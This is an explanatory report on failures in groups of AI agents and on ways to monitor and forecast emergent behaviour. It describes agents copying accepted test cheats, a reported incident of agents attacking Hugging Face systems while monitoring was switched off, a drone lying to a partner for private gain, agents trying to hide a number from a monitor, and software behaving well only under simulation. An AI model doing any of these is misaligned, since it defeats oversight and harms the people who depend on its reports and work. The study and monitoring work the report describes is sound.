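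Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and no code carried a label. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the label experiments, because cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned. Repeated failure may also have contributed, since 14% of agents in a separate test cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

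The habit depended heavily on memory. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting agents afresh between tasks may be an easy precaution, though it also discards anything useful they have learned.

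In a 2026 incident outside any designed group experiment, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated through unintended channels and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation says some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. It is unclear how much being in a group contributed to the attack, because the agents had probably already been looking for ways to cheat when they found one another, and OpenAI had switched off its usual monitoring.

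### Authority, private gain and warnings

Huang and colleagues looked for group failures more broadly by running controlled simulations of fifteen risks, including price collusion, resource hoarding and messages that lose their meaning as agents pass them on.

One simulation tested deference to authority by having five agents handle a medical case in sequence. The second agent recommended the treatment given in guidelines, and the third, which played a senior doctor with strong biases, recommended a worse one. The fourth checked the plan and the fifth made the final decision. When the instructions for the last two agents did not mention the doctor's standing, they chose the right treatment in all ten runs. When the instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, they chose the wrong one in all ten, even though they were also told that authorities can be wrong. The effect is clear,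 but all the runs used the same clinical information.

Another simulation tested whether an agent would pass on information honestly. Two drones explored a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points. Only the first drone could see the values, and it had to report them to the second, which chose a cell before the first did. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score and, as a secondary goal, their own. The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values, often understating a good cell's value so that it could take the cell itself. In the example Huang and colleagues print, at least three of the four rounds still produced the highest possible team score, so the lies mainly changed who got the points. The false reports would still mislead anyone who later used them as a map.

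Warnings in the instructions often failed. In one test, five agents shared 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the total request exceeded 20, the system multiplied each request by (20/total)². If all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4. If one requests 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others about 2.8, but if all five request 8, each gets only 2. Instructing the agents to prioritise avoiding overload reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In another test, agents had to divide three steps of a project and were told that the project would fail if any step was left over. When two of the steps were unattractive, all three runs failed.

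These instructions asked agents to give up something while the rules still rewarded them for taking it. Warnings worked better in Vaid's experiments when they came from teammates during the task and the system had not yet accepted the cheat. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Timing and incentives therefore seem to matter as much as wording.

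Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, add evidence from simulated office work with ten recent models. In one workflow, several service agents could each compensate a customer up to a personal limit, while the company also limited the total. Together, the agents exceeded the company's limit in 47 of 60 runs. Authority mattered here too, but less than in the medical simulation. Agents reviewing an incident publicly endorsed a false explanation in 20% of runs when a powerful vice-president proposed it and in 1.7% when an intern did.

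Ma and colleagues also repaired the workflows instead of adding warnings. One repair made requests carry the original requester's permissions from agent to agent, so that a specialist would not release restricted information to somebody without access. In 100 retests across five kinds of failure, the original failure recurred three times. The retests used only one model, and new audits found 30 other problems, so the repairs did not make the workflows safe in general.

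### Does mixing models protect a group?

Mixing models should help most when failures come from shared blind spots. Across four families of small models, Begin and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.40 between families, compared with 0.68 within one. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2 independent agents, compared with 1.4 at a correlation of 0.68. The 2.2 figure applies only if all ten agents come from different families. Five agents from each of two families, with correlations of 0.60 within a family and 0.40 between them, are worth about 1.9.

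The benefit is easier to judge with two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults (p = 0.1). The probability that both miss the same fault is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlations below come from question answering, so they only illustrate what might happen in review work.

| Second reviewer | Error correlation | Faults per 1,000 that both miss |
|---|---|---|
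| Fully independent | 0 | 10 |
| Model from another family | 0.40 | 46 |
| Copy of the same model | 0.68 | 71 |

A reviewer from another model family would miss about a third fewer faults, but still more than four times as many as a fully independent reviewer. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore recommends that the model monitoring a group ideally come from a different family than the group's members.

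The gain from using several suppliers may be smaller than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models agree with one another more than they agree with the correct answers, especially when they are large or come from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate a system's diversity. Giving copies of one model different roles may achieve almost as much as using different models. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies roles such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

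*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that in open-ended work, groups of different models without a hierarchy produced a wider range of ideas than any of the single-model groups it tested. This variety does not by itself make a group safer.

Mixing different models limits imitation only if some of them resist it. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-4.1 agents cheated 86% of the time after seeing a single accepted cheat, compared with 9% without one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Such agents could slow the spread of cheating through a network and give early warning of it, but Vaid did not test networks that mixed models. A buyer also cannot assume that the same model will always resist. Vaid cites another experiment, with different tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats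 far more often than GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues likewise found that no model was safest across all five failures they studied.

Mixing agents from different makers can also bring back the problem of the two cars, because they are more likely to have learned different conventions. Copies of one model often agree without discussion, though the convention they settle on may be biased. Agents that have to coordinate therefore need a common rule, whoever made them, and variety is most useful among agents that check one another's work.

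### From simulation to deployment

Simulations are good for showing that a mechanism exists and what causes it. Vaid could show agents the same cheat and change only its label, which would be almost impossible in a working company. An operator should expect the same mechanisms in a real system but not the same percentages, which small details of the set-up can change greatly. One sentence about how the check worked raised cheating from 6% to 44% before any agent had seen a cheat, and one description of a doctor changed ten decisions from correct to wrong.

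The experiments probably exaggerate the danger in some ways. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Many experiments also start with a planted cheat, a rigged set of facts or incompatible orders. But the experiments may also understate the danger, because real agents can run for weeks, keep memories and meet far more partners.

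Results also go out of date quickly. Several of Huang and colleagues' tests used GPT-4o or its smaller version. In one of them, two agents tried to pass a secret number past a monitor and failed in all ten runs, which is weak evidence of what current models could hide. In Anthropic's conflict test, the usual outcome changed from force or stalemate to truce within a few model generations, although the newest agents still sometimes used force first.

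The experiments do not measure how often the triggering events occur in deployed systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the 94% figure describes what happens after a cheat is accepted. To estimate how often cheats appear in ordinary work, operators would need records of what every agent in the group saw and when.

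## Observing the whole while it runs

Records of what each agent did and when are hard to combine. Messages take time to arrive, so any report about another agent describes its past. Clocks also differ, so two events that different agents log at noon may have happened a second apart, in either order. If someone asks every robot in a warehouse for its state, the answers will come from different moments and may together describe a situation that was never possible.

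### One token, counted twice or not at all

Suppose two robots, A and B, take turns at a doorway by passing a single token, a digital permit that lets its holder enter. The token is always with A, on its way to B, with B, or on its way back to A. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) uses a similar system to show how a careless reading can give a wrong picture of the system's state.

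- **Two tokens.** An observer records A while A holds the token. A then sends it, and the observer records the connection to B, which now carries the token.
- **No token.** The observer records the connection first, while it is still empty. A then sends the token, and the observer records A and B, neither of which has it.

Each reading was correct when the observer took it, but one of the records, A's or the connection's, was taken before A sent the token and the other after. A program acting on the result might count no token and issue a new one, which could let both robots enter the doorway, or it might count two and cancel the only one.

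### The snapshot algorithm

Chandy and Lamport compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. No single picture covers the scene, the photographers cannot all press the button at once, and they cannot ask the birds to hold still. Their algorithm coordinates the pictures with a marker, an extra message that has no effect on the agents' work:

1. Any agent can start. It records its own state, then sends a marker along each of its outgoing connections before it sends anything else.
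2. An agent that receives its first marker records its own state and records the connection that brought the marker as empty. It then sends markers along its own outgoing connections, again before anything else.
3. If an agent has already recorded its state when a marker arrives, it records the contents of that connection. These are the messages that arrived along it after the agent recorded itself and before the marker.
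4. When every agent has received a marker on every incoming connection, the agents send in their records and somebody assembles them.

If A starts the snapshot while it holds the token, it sends the marker before the token. B therefore records no token at itself or on the connection, and the count is one. If A starts just after sending the token, the token travels ahead of the marker, and B may send the token back before the marker arrives. B then records no token, but A receives the token ahead of B's marker and records it as in transit, so the count is again one.

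Twenty robots, each connected directly to all the others, could take a snapshot without stopping work. They would exchange 20 × 19 = 380 markers per snapshot, plus the messages that collect the records.

### What a snapshot guarantees

Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have gone from its state at the start of the snapshot to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end, though the recorded state may never have occurred. In one of their examples, the first process sends a message, and the second sends one before the first message arrives. The snapshot shows the second message on its way and the first not yet sent. The system would have been in that state if the second process had sent its message first, and that order is consistent with everything either process had received by then.

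A snapshot is enough to detect stable properties, which remain true once they become true. Examples are the loss of the token and a deadlock that nobody breaks from outside. If a snapshot shows a deadlock, the system is still deadlocked when the snapshot ends. If it shows none, the system was not deadlocked when the snapshot began, though it may be by now. A snapshot can therefore show whether a robot that has waited five minutes is in a closed circle of waiting robots or is just waiting for a slow partner.

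Snapshots can miss a brief hazard. If two robots are in the doorway together for three seconds, a snapshot taken once a minute will probably miss it. Even a snapshot that starts during those seconds may record one robot after it has left. More frequent snapshots are more likely to catch the hazard, but preventing it requires a forecast.

A snapshot can also show two robots in a doorway together when they never were. Suppose B's rule is to enter only after A has left. If B waits for a message from A that the way is clear, no snapshot can show both inside, because a marker that A sent while inside would reach B before that message. If B relies on its camera instead, A can record itself inside, leave, and have its marker reach B after B has entered. The snapshot then shows both robots in the doorway. The proof covers only agents that influence each other through recorded messages, but robots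 also influence each other through the space they share.

The algorithm also assumes that the processes and connections stay fixed and that every message arrives in order and without errors. A wireless network needs extra software to deliver messages this way. In a mixed fleet, every maker would have to build in the markers, and every agent would have to record its state truthfully. The drone that misled its partner about the grid shows that the last condition can fail.

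### Checking a formula in pieces

A runtime monitor checks a requirement continuously, but in a decentralised system no single monitor can observe everything the requirement mentions. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) gives each component its own monitor and has the monitors share the checking. Requirements are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". One example, for a seat-belt warning, requires that at all times either the car is slow or every occupied seat has a fastened belt. The readings come from different parts of the car, and sending all of them to one place would burden a network that critical functions also use.

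A monitor can give three verdicts. "True" means that the requirement holds however the system continues, "false" means that no continuation can satisfy it, and "?" means that the outcome still depends on how the system continues. For the doorway, the only definite verdict possible is "false" for "never both" and "true" for "each eventually". Some requirements, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", can never receive a definite verdict, because a late answer may still come and a new request may go unanswered.

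At each step, a monitor rewrites its formula by evaluating the parts that its own observations settle and keeping the rest for later. If part of the formula depends on something the monitor cannot observe, the monitor rewrites that part to refer to the past and sends the formula to a monitor that can evaluate that part.

Suppose that three robots, A, B and C, must at some moment all be at their loading points, and each monitor can observe only its own robot. At step 0, A and B are in place but C is not. At step 1 all three are, and afterwards they leave. In Bauer and Falcone's example, which has this form, the verdict arrives as follows:

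| Step | What the monitors do |
|---|---|
| 1 | C finds its own robot in place and asks A whether A and B were in place too |
| 2 | A looks one step back, confirms its own part and passes the question about B to B |
| 3 | B looks two steps back, confirms the last part and reports "true" |

The verdict comes two steps late. Bauer and Falcone proved that the delay never exceeds the number of components, and that each monitor needs to store only that many past observations.

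A simulation of three components compared the method with a central monitor that received every observation. The decentralised monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as the central one for randomly generated formulas, and between 4% and 22% as many for nine common patterns of requirement. The average delay was always under two thirds of a step.

These savings are probably smaller than they look. The central monitor in the comparison received a message from every component at every step, even when nothing had changed. The figures also count messages but not their length, and a decentralised monitor sends whole formulas, which can grow as open questions accumulate. *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (2018) notes that DecentMon3, a later version of Bauer and Falcone's tool, limits this growth. The paper's own method first turns the formula into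 a graph of the ways to satisfy it, then orders the processes by how many of the formula's basic statements they contribute, or by how many branches of the graph they contribute to.

Bauer and Falcone's method handles partial views but not differing clocks. It assumes that all components move in step and that every message arrives by the next step. The networks inside cars and aircraft can meet these assumptions, but a hospital's wireless network connecting robots from several makers generally cannot. For systems without a common clock, Bauer and Falcone point to a procedure by Sen and colleagues that checks whether any order of events compatible with the records would violate the requirement. Like a snapshot, this check can report something that might have happened but did not.

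A component must also be able to determine whether each basic statement is true or false. This is easy for "the robot is at its loading point", but for "this message encourages a teammate to cheat", a monitor would need another model's judgement, which may be wrong.

### When nobody has written down what to look for

Snapshots and monitors check for conditions that somebody has thought to specify. *Challenges in Detecting Emergent Behavior in System Testing* (2021), a presentation to the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), examined a company whose integration tests missed unwanted behaviour. Tests with fixed acceptance criteria did not detect emergent behaviour, partly because some expectations of the product had never been stated. Experts who read through the test data did detect it, but their work was expensive, the company prioritised it only in certain phases of a project,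 and the experts often lacked information about what a test was for.

The presentation compares two ways to automate part of this work. One tracks a few measurements of the whole system, which takes few resources but gives little indication of which part is responsible. The other checks every component, which helps locate the cause but takes more resources. INCOSE recommends the first for this company but says experts would still have to analyse some data by hand. The evidence comes from a single firm, but the finding about acceptance criteria is consistent with the stand-off at the doorway.

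One measurement of the whole is how orderly it is. Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006), in *Quantitative Emergence*, defined emergence as the formation of order from disorder and measured it with entropy, a quantity from information theory. Divide a floor into cells and write pᵢ for the share of robots in cell i. The entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where empty cells count as zero. The amount of emergence is the fall in H from an earlier moment to a later one. With eight robots and eight cells:

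| Where the robots are | Entropy | Fall from an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| One in each cell | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Four in one cell, the others in a cell each | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Four in each of two cells | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| All in one cell | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Mnif and Müller-Schloer proposed an observer that contains such detectors and works with a controller that can intervene. What the observer can detect depends on what it measures. If two of eight robots block each other in neighbouring cells while the other six each have a cell to themselves, the entropy of the positions stays at 3 bits and the detector registers nothing. Measuring speeds or waiting times might reveal the deadlock, but somebody has to choose to measure them first.

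*Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024) looks for order in the whole pattern of movement. It arranges recorded trajectories in a matrix and calculates the matrix's singular values, which indicate how many independent patterns the movements contain. If a few shared patterns explain most of the movement, the values fall steeply and then level off at a sharp bend, or "knee". With noise, they decline more gradually. In tests on simulated flocks, recordings of birds and random motion, the angle of the knee was the most promising of eight measures.

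### Detection by the agents themselves

Chen, Du and Wang (2024) point out in *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* that entropy measures need a monitor with direct access to every agent's state. *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2017) avoids this with DETect, a detector that runs on each agent. DETect relies on the feedback from the whole to its parts that Fromm used to classify emergence. For example, a car's speed depends little on nearby cars on an open road, but heavily on them in a jam. A detector in the car can register that change without a definition of a jam.

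In DETect, each agent uses statistics to choose which of its own properties and which features of its surroundings to track, then monitors the relationship between them. When that relationship changes significantly, the agent compares its observations with those of its neighbours. If enough agents have detected a similar change at the same time, DETect raises an alert that emergent behaviour has formed or dissolved.

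O'Toole's thesis on the same detector, *Decentralised detection of emergence in complex adaptive systems* (2016), tested it on simulated flocks, pedestrians and road traffic. The detector identified when emergent behaviour formed in all three simulations, but identified when it ended only in the pedestrian and traffic simulations. According to Chen and colleagues, the original evaluation checked whether alerts were more frequent during emergent periods, not how close they came to the moment of change. When Chen and colleagues tested the timing as well, DETect did much worse. They also tested their own successor, HiSTCLED, which uses neural networks. The F1 score in the table combines the share of real changes that a detector finds with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

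| Simulation | Agents | F1, DETect | F1, HiSTCLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds forming a flock | 150 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrians forming lanes | 382 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Congestion on Manhattan's roads | 2,522 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

A detector that finds 39% of real changes and is right in 39% of its alerts would score 0.39. This is a poor score, and traffic is the most realistic of the three tests because its routes came from records of real cars. HiSTCLED also learned from recordings of the same simulation, and a newly assembled fleet would have no such recordings.

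Each agent in HiSTCLED reports only a number between 0 and 1, so firms could take part without revealing positions or plans. The numbers go to regional monitors and from there to a global one. The global monitor brings back part of the problem that DETect was meant to avoid, because somebody has to run it and the others have to trust it.

### Order is not harm

All these methods detect order or a change in it, which may or may not be harmful. Pedestrians who form lanes, for example, get past one another more easily. When eight robots gather in one cell, the entropy falls by 3 bits whether they are blocking a fire exit or charging overnight.

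A detector of order can still be useful if it only triggers a closer check. For example, detecting a cluster of robots near a doorway could trigger a snapshot, which would distinguish a deadlock from a moving queue. How well this works depends on how much effort each check takes. A detector that runs once a minute and gives a false alarm 1% of the time will produce about 14 false alarms a day. An automatic snapshot can easily handle that many, but a person who had to walk over each time would soon stop going. The detector will also miss failures that leave the measured order unchanged, such as the two robots that block each other while the rest stay spread out.

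*SAFER* (2023, in print 2024), a proposal for safety assurances, combines runtime verification with anomaly detection. Runtime verification compares a running system with written requirements, while anomaly detection looks for departures from its usual behaviour. Each method covers a gap in the other. A monitor can determine whether two robots in a doorway violate a requirement, but only if somebody has written that requirement. An anomaly detector can flag an unusual pattern of waiting that nobody had described, but it cannot determine whether the pattern matters. Once an engineer has explained the alarm, they can write the missing requirement for the monitors to check.

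Anomaly detection depends on a record of normal operation, which can include harmful behaviour. If robots have blocked each other at one doorway several times a day since they arrived, the detector will treat this as normal. The record also goes out of date. INCOSE's presentation recommends updating the training data as the product develops and setting thresholds that are neither too wide nor too sensitive. One company can do this for its own product, but in a mixed fleet with several owners, the record is least reliable just after an update or the arrival of a new type of robot, when it is needed most.

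## Predicting global behaviour at runtime

A snapshot that shows two robots blocking a doorway comes too late to prevent the stand-off. One robot has to slow down a few seconds earlier, which requires predicting the problem. A well-known argument holds that such predictions are impossible for many complex systems.

### Step by step, or faster

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can predict it faster than working through every step. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that such processes explain why complex systems in nature are so hard to model. The idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence. Applied to a group of agents, it leads to the pessimistic conclusion that the group can be predicted only by simulating every step it takes, and that the forecast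 therefore arrives no sooner than the event.

Simulations of robots and vehicles can usually finish before the real events happen. Irreducibility limits how many steps a simulation can skip, but a computer can take each step much faster than a machine can move. Suppose a simulator needs 10 microseconds to advance one robot by a tenth of a second. Simulating 20 robots for ten seconds takes 2,000 updates, or 20 milliseconds. Nobody knows the robots' exact starting positions, but the simulator could try 50 variations of them within one second.

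A forecast can be useful without being exact, contrary to another of the argument's assumptions, because a safety decision often needs only a bound. Robot B can safely enter the doorway if robot A cannot reach it within the next three seconds, even if A's exact future position is unknown.

A coarse description may also be predictable when the details are not. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on cellular automata, in this case rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 different rules. For each rule, the researchers grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a simplified value and looked for a new rule that predicts the blocks. Write s for the starting row, A for one step of the original rule, B for one step of the new rule, C for the simplification and N for the number of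 cells in a block. The new rule works if, for every s and every number of steps t,

C(Aᴺᵗ(s)) = Bᵗ(C(s))

Running the original system and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as simplifying first and then running the new rule.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks follow a simple rule, under which a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Solid stretches of ones therefore shrink steadily from both ends. Without simulating the row, an observer can predict that a stretch of 300 ones between zeros will be gone after 150 steps, whatever the rest of the row does.

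Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these are as complicated as the originals. Rule 110 was the only rule they knew to be proven irreducible, and the predictable description they found for it is trivial. It records where the pattern 01010 appears, but rule 110 never produces that pattern, so there is nothing to record after the first step. An irreducible system can therefore have predictable aspects, but these may not include collisions or deadlocks.

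### When the simulation costs as much as the system

The pessimistic argument is much stronger for language-model agents. An agent chooses its next step by running its model on everything it has read so far, so a faithful simulation has to run the same model on the same text. If five agents take 20 steps each, simulating one future requires 100 model calls. Because the outputs are partly random, a forecaster might want 50 futures, or 5,000 calls. The simulations can run in parallel, but each may still take as long as the real run. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how long it took to run agent teams and verify their results, and the averages reached tens of seconds per run.

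A simulation can save time when the real agents are mostly waiting, for instance for a customer to reply, but the simulator then has to generate the reply. It also needs each agent's model, instructions and memory, which firms rarely share when they run agents in the same system. Methods for predicting how teams of language-model agents will behave therefore mostly look for warning signs in the record of the run so far.

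### Fleets of every possible size

Computability theory sets another limit. *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) considers families of systems with one member for each number of processes, and proves that no general method can determine whether all members of such a family meet a given requirement. The proof uses a family in which the system with n processes imitates a computer program for n steps and raises a flag if the program has stopped by then. Some system raises the flag if and only if the program eventually stops. A general method for checking all sizes would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had proved unsolvable.

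The theorem still allows a particular fleet to be checked. A fleet operating now has a definite number of robots, and if each has finitely many states, a program can in principle examine every combination of states. The theorem also covers arbitrary families of systems, and some restricted families are easier to check. Emerson and Namjoshi showed in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems* that the question is decidable for one control process and any number of identical user processes that all move in step.

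Another approach is to find a cutoff, a number of processes large enough that checking a system of that size settles the question for all larger ones. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) shows that the question is decidable whenever a cutoff exists, but undecidable for some ways of connecting the processes. Cutoffs can be inconveniently large. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) describes a simple process that can reach a certain state only if at least 16 copies are running, so a test with 15 would never reveal it. Similar processes with two cycles, whose lengths p₁ and p₂ have no common factor, need p₁ × p₂ + 1 copies, so cycles of 9 and 10 states would need 91.

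These positive results depend on the processes being identical, or nearly so. A mixed fleet doesn't meet that condition, and the differences between its agents also make it much harder to check, even when its size is known.

### Twenty agents and 10²⁰ states

If 20 agents have ten possible states each, the group has 10²⁰ joint states. When the agents are interchangeable, a program only has to count how many are in each state.

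| Twenty agents with ten states each | Joint states | Time to check at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 10²⁰ | About 3,200 years |
| Four makes, with five identical agents of each | About 1.6 × 10¹³ | About 4.5 hours |
| All identical | 10,015,005 | A hundredth of a second |

An averaged model avoids the problem by tracking only the fraction of agents in each of the ten states, whatever the fleet's size, but this hides rare events. Suppose each of the 20 robots independently spends 5% of its time at one doorway. The averaged model puts 5% of the fleet there, which is one robot. But five or more will be there together about 0.26% of the time, or nearly four minutes a day. If five robots are enough to jam the doorway, the averaged model will not predict these jams.

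No forecasting method escapes this trade-off between detail and speed. The main ones differ in what they leave out.

### Rehearsing a manoeuvre

The most direct method is to simulate what the agents are about to do and let them act only if the result is acceptable. Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur (2022), in *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots*, outlined how this might work for two different robots that are carrying a load together when an obstacle approaches. Their method has nine steps in three phases:

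1. **Learning, on the robots.** Each robot senses its situation, selects simplified models of the behaviour that matters (such as timing or communication) and shares them with live data.
2. **Prediction, in the cloud.** A simulator runs the robots' models together, faster than real time, and records the planned reactions. A safety evaluator compares these with the system's safety goals.
3. **Reaction, on the robots.** The robots adjust their behaviour and share the result. A monitor then compares what they actually do with what the simulation approved.

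The output is a range of movements that the evaluator classifies as safe, with fallback actions in case an obstacle suddenly appears. Each robot makes the final decision itself, because only it has the latest view of its surroundings.

This vision paper reports no measurements of how often the forecasts were right or whether they arrived in time. In 2022, Cioroaica and colleagues were still building the framework and planned a qualitative feasibility study, followed by a quantitative one. The simulation platform they were extending could already test how cooperating robots avoid static obstacles.

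Even if the framework worked, every maker would still have to supply an accurate simplified model with each function, and a wrong model could get a dangerous manoeuvre approved. Malicious software might also detect that it was in a simulation, for example because it entered the same state more often than real time would allow, and behave well until the simulation ended. Cioroaica and colleagues hope that narrow models, which test only one aspect at a time, will make this harder.

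### Recalculating the odds

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an outcome without simulating individual runs of the system. A model checker takes a list of states, the probability of moving from each to the others, and a requirement such as "the robot fails on fewer than 5% of its trips", then turns these into equations and solves them. At runtime, it updates the probabilities from recent observations and repeats the calculation.

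Suppose a robot tries to pass through a corridor. On each attempt it breaks down with probability 0.02, another robot blocks it with probability b, and otherwise it gets through. A blocked robot needs human help a quarter of the time and tries again the rest of the time. If F is the probability that the trip ends in a breakdown or a call for help, then

F = 0.02 + b × (0.25 + 0.75F), so F = (0.02 + 0.25b) / (1 − 0.75b)

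When the blocking probability b is 0.08, the failure probability F is 4.3%, and the robot meets the requirement. If more robots arrive and b rises to 0.16, F rises to 6.8%. The program can then compare this route with others. A longer route with a breakdown probability of 0.03 and a blocking probability of 0.04 has a failure probability of 4.1%, so the robot should take it.

The result is only as accurate as the estimated probabilities. If other robots blocked 16 of the last 100 attempts, the true value of b could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.24, so F could be between 4.9% and 9.8%. A hundred observations are therefore too few to be sure that the requirement has failed, and the traffic may have changed again by the time the robot has made several hundred.

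Calinescu and colleagues helped develop this approach for software that reconfigures itself. Their 2015 work introduced DECIDE, in which each component checks its own model and agrees on what it will contribute to the whole system. This agreement is a form of contract, and it avoids the need for one enormous joint model. Cioroaica and colleagues credit the 2015 work with providing guarantees for decisions that several controllers make together.

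### Where a robot could be in three seconds

Reachability analysis uses the system's current state and physical limits, such as top speed and braking power. It calculates every state that the system could reach by each moment in a short period, regardless of what the agents intend, and checks whether any of those states is dangerous.

Suppose robot A is 4 metres from the doorway and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. It can accelerate by 0.5 metres per second each second, up to a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, so it needs at least about 2.8 seconds to reach the doorway. Robot B can therefore go through safely if it takes no more than 2.8 seconds, even if it knows nothing about A's policy.

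This is a guarantee if the measurements and limits are correct, so it suits agents from different makers. But the range of possibilities grows quickly. After ten seconds, A could be anywhere from half a metre to 14.75 metres further on, and B would have to assume the doorway was occupied. If both robots are equally cautious, both will wait. The method ensures that the robots are never both in the doorway, but not that each eventually gets through.

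Permissions can limit what a software agent can reach, much as top speed limits a physical agent. Spera's closure calculation lists everything that a group could obtain by combining its capabilities, which makes it a reachability analysis that leaves out time.

### Averages and tipping points

Population equations describe how the fractions in an averaged model change. Suppose agents copy a harmful shortcut from one another, as Vaid's agents copied cheats. Let x be the share that uses the shortcut, β the rate at which users pass it on and γ the rate at which they abandon it. If every agent is equally likely to meet every other,

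dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − γx

The model uses the two rates and the current share to forecast x over time. If β is smaller than γ, the shortcut dies out. If β is twice γ, it spreads until half the agents use it. The forecast is more reliable for larger groups, because random deviations typically shrink with the square root of the number of agents. It is less reliable when agents meet only a few neighbours, as in Vaid's large networks, and it can't predict which agents will misbehave.

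The point where β equals γ is a tipping point, and a system that approaches one slowly may give a warning. Near the tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Suppose γ is 1 per hour and a few agents pick up the shortcut:

| Rate of passing it on (β), per hour | Time for a small outbreak to halve | Correlation between hourly readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 hours | 0.61 |
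| 0.9 | 7 hours | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 35 hours | 0.98 |

An observer who knows neither rate can still use a record of just one measurement over time to notice that disturbances are lasting longer or that successive readings are becoming more alike. These signs can warn of unwanted behaviour, but they do not show when it will start. The warning may also be false, since disturbances can last longer for harmless reasons.

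There may also be no warning, because a sudden shock pushes a system past its tipping point without a gradual approach that an observer could detect. One example is the cut in processing power that left Huang and colleagues' database overloaded.

### Rare collisions in the air

Forecasting rare disasters requires a different kind of simulation, because ordinary simulation takes too long to produce enough of them. *Emergent Behaviour* (Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa, 2016) describes the problem in air traffic, where pilots and controllers take 10 to 100 actions per flight hour. Incidents happen about once in 10,000 flight hours, accidents once in ten million and mid-air collisions once in a billion. A simulator that covered 1,000 flight hours every second would take over 11 days on average to produce one collision, and more than three years to produce the hundred or so needed for an estimate accurate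 to about 10%.

One way to estimate the probability of a rare collision is to divide the path to it into stages. Researchers choose events that must happen first, such as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles of each other, then within 2. They run many copies of the simulation and record what share reaches the first stage. They duplicate the successful copies, continue them with new random events and record what share reaches the next stage. The product of the shares is the estimated probability of a collision. If there are nine stages and each has a probability of one in ten, the product is one in a billion, and 1,000 copies per stage require only 9,000 partial runs. The estimate is unbiased under certain conditions, chiefly that the model's future depends only on its present state.

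Simulation can also reveal weaknesses that analysing components misses. Blom and colleagues describe a plan for a departure runway that other aircraft would often cross. An alarm would alert the controller when two aircraft were using the runway at once, and the controller would warn the pilots. Conventional analysis, which traces chains of causes and effects in fault trees and event trees, predicted that the alarm would significantly reduce the risk. A simulation of everyone involved showed that it would reduce the risk little. In most cases where the controller could warn a pilot in time, one of the pilots had already noticed the danger and begun to react. When the pilots had not noticed, the warning often came too late to help.

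The alarm often fails in the cases that the pilots miss, so multiplying their separate failure rates would understate the risk, as it would for two reviewers that miss the same problems. Testing the alarm alone would not reveal this, because the result depends on when the pilots react.

The same approach can show that a decentralised system works better than expected. Blom and colleagues simulated a design in which aircraft keep apart without a ground controller. Each aircraft broadcasts its planned route and revises it until it no longer conflicts with the others, and a short-term system handles any conflicts that remain. Even with traffic three times as dense as in a busy sector in 2005, serious losses of separation were rarer than in controlled British airspace at the time. The short-term system dealt with unexpected deviations better than its designers had expected, but much of the benefit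 disappeared when the route planning did not work properly. The researchers also raised the traffic to six times the 2005 level to look for a tipping point and found none.

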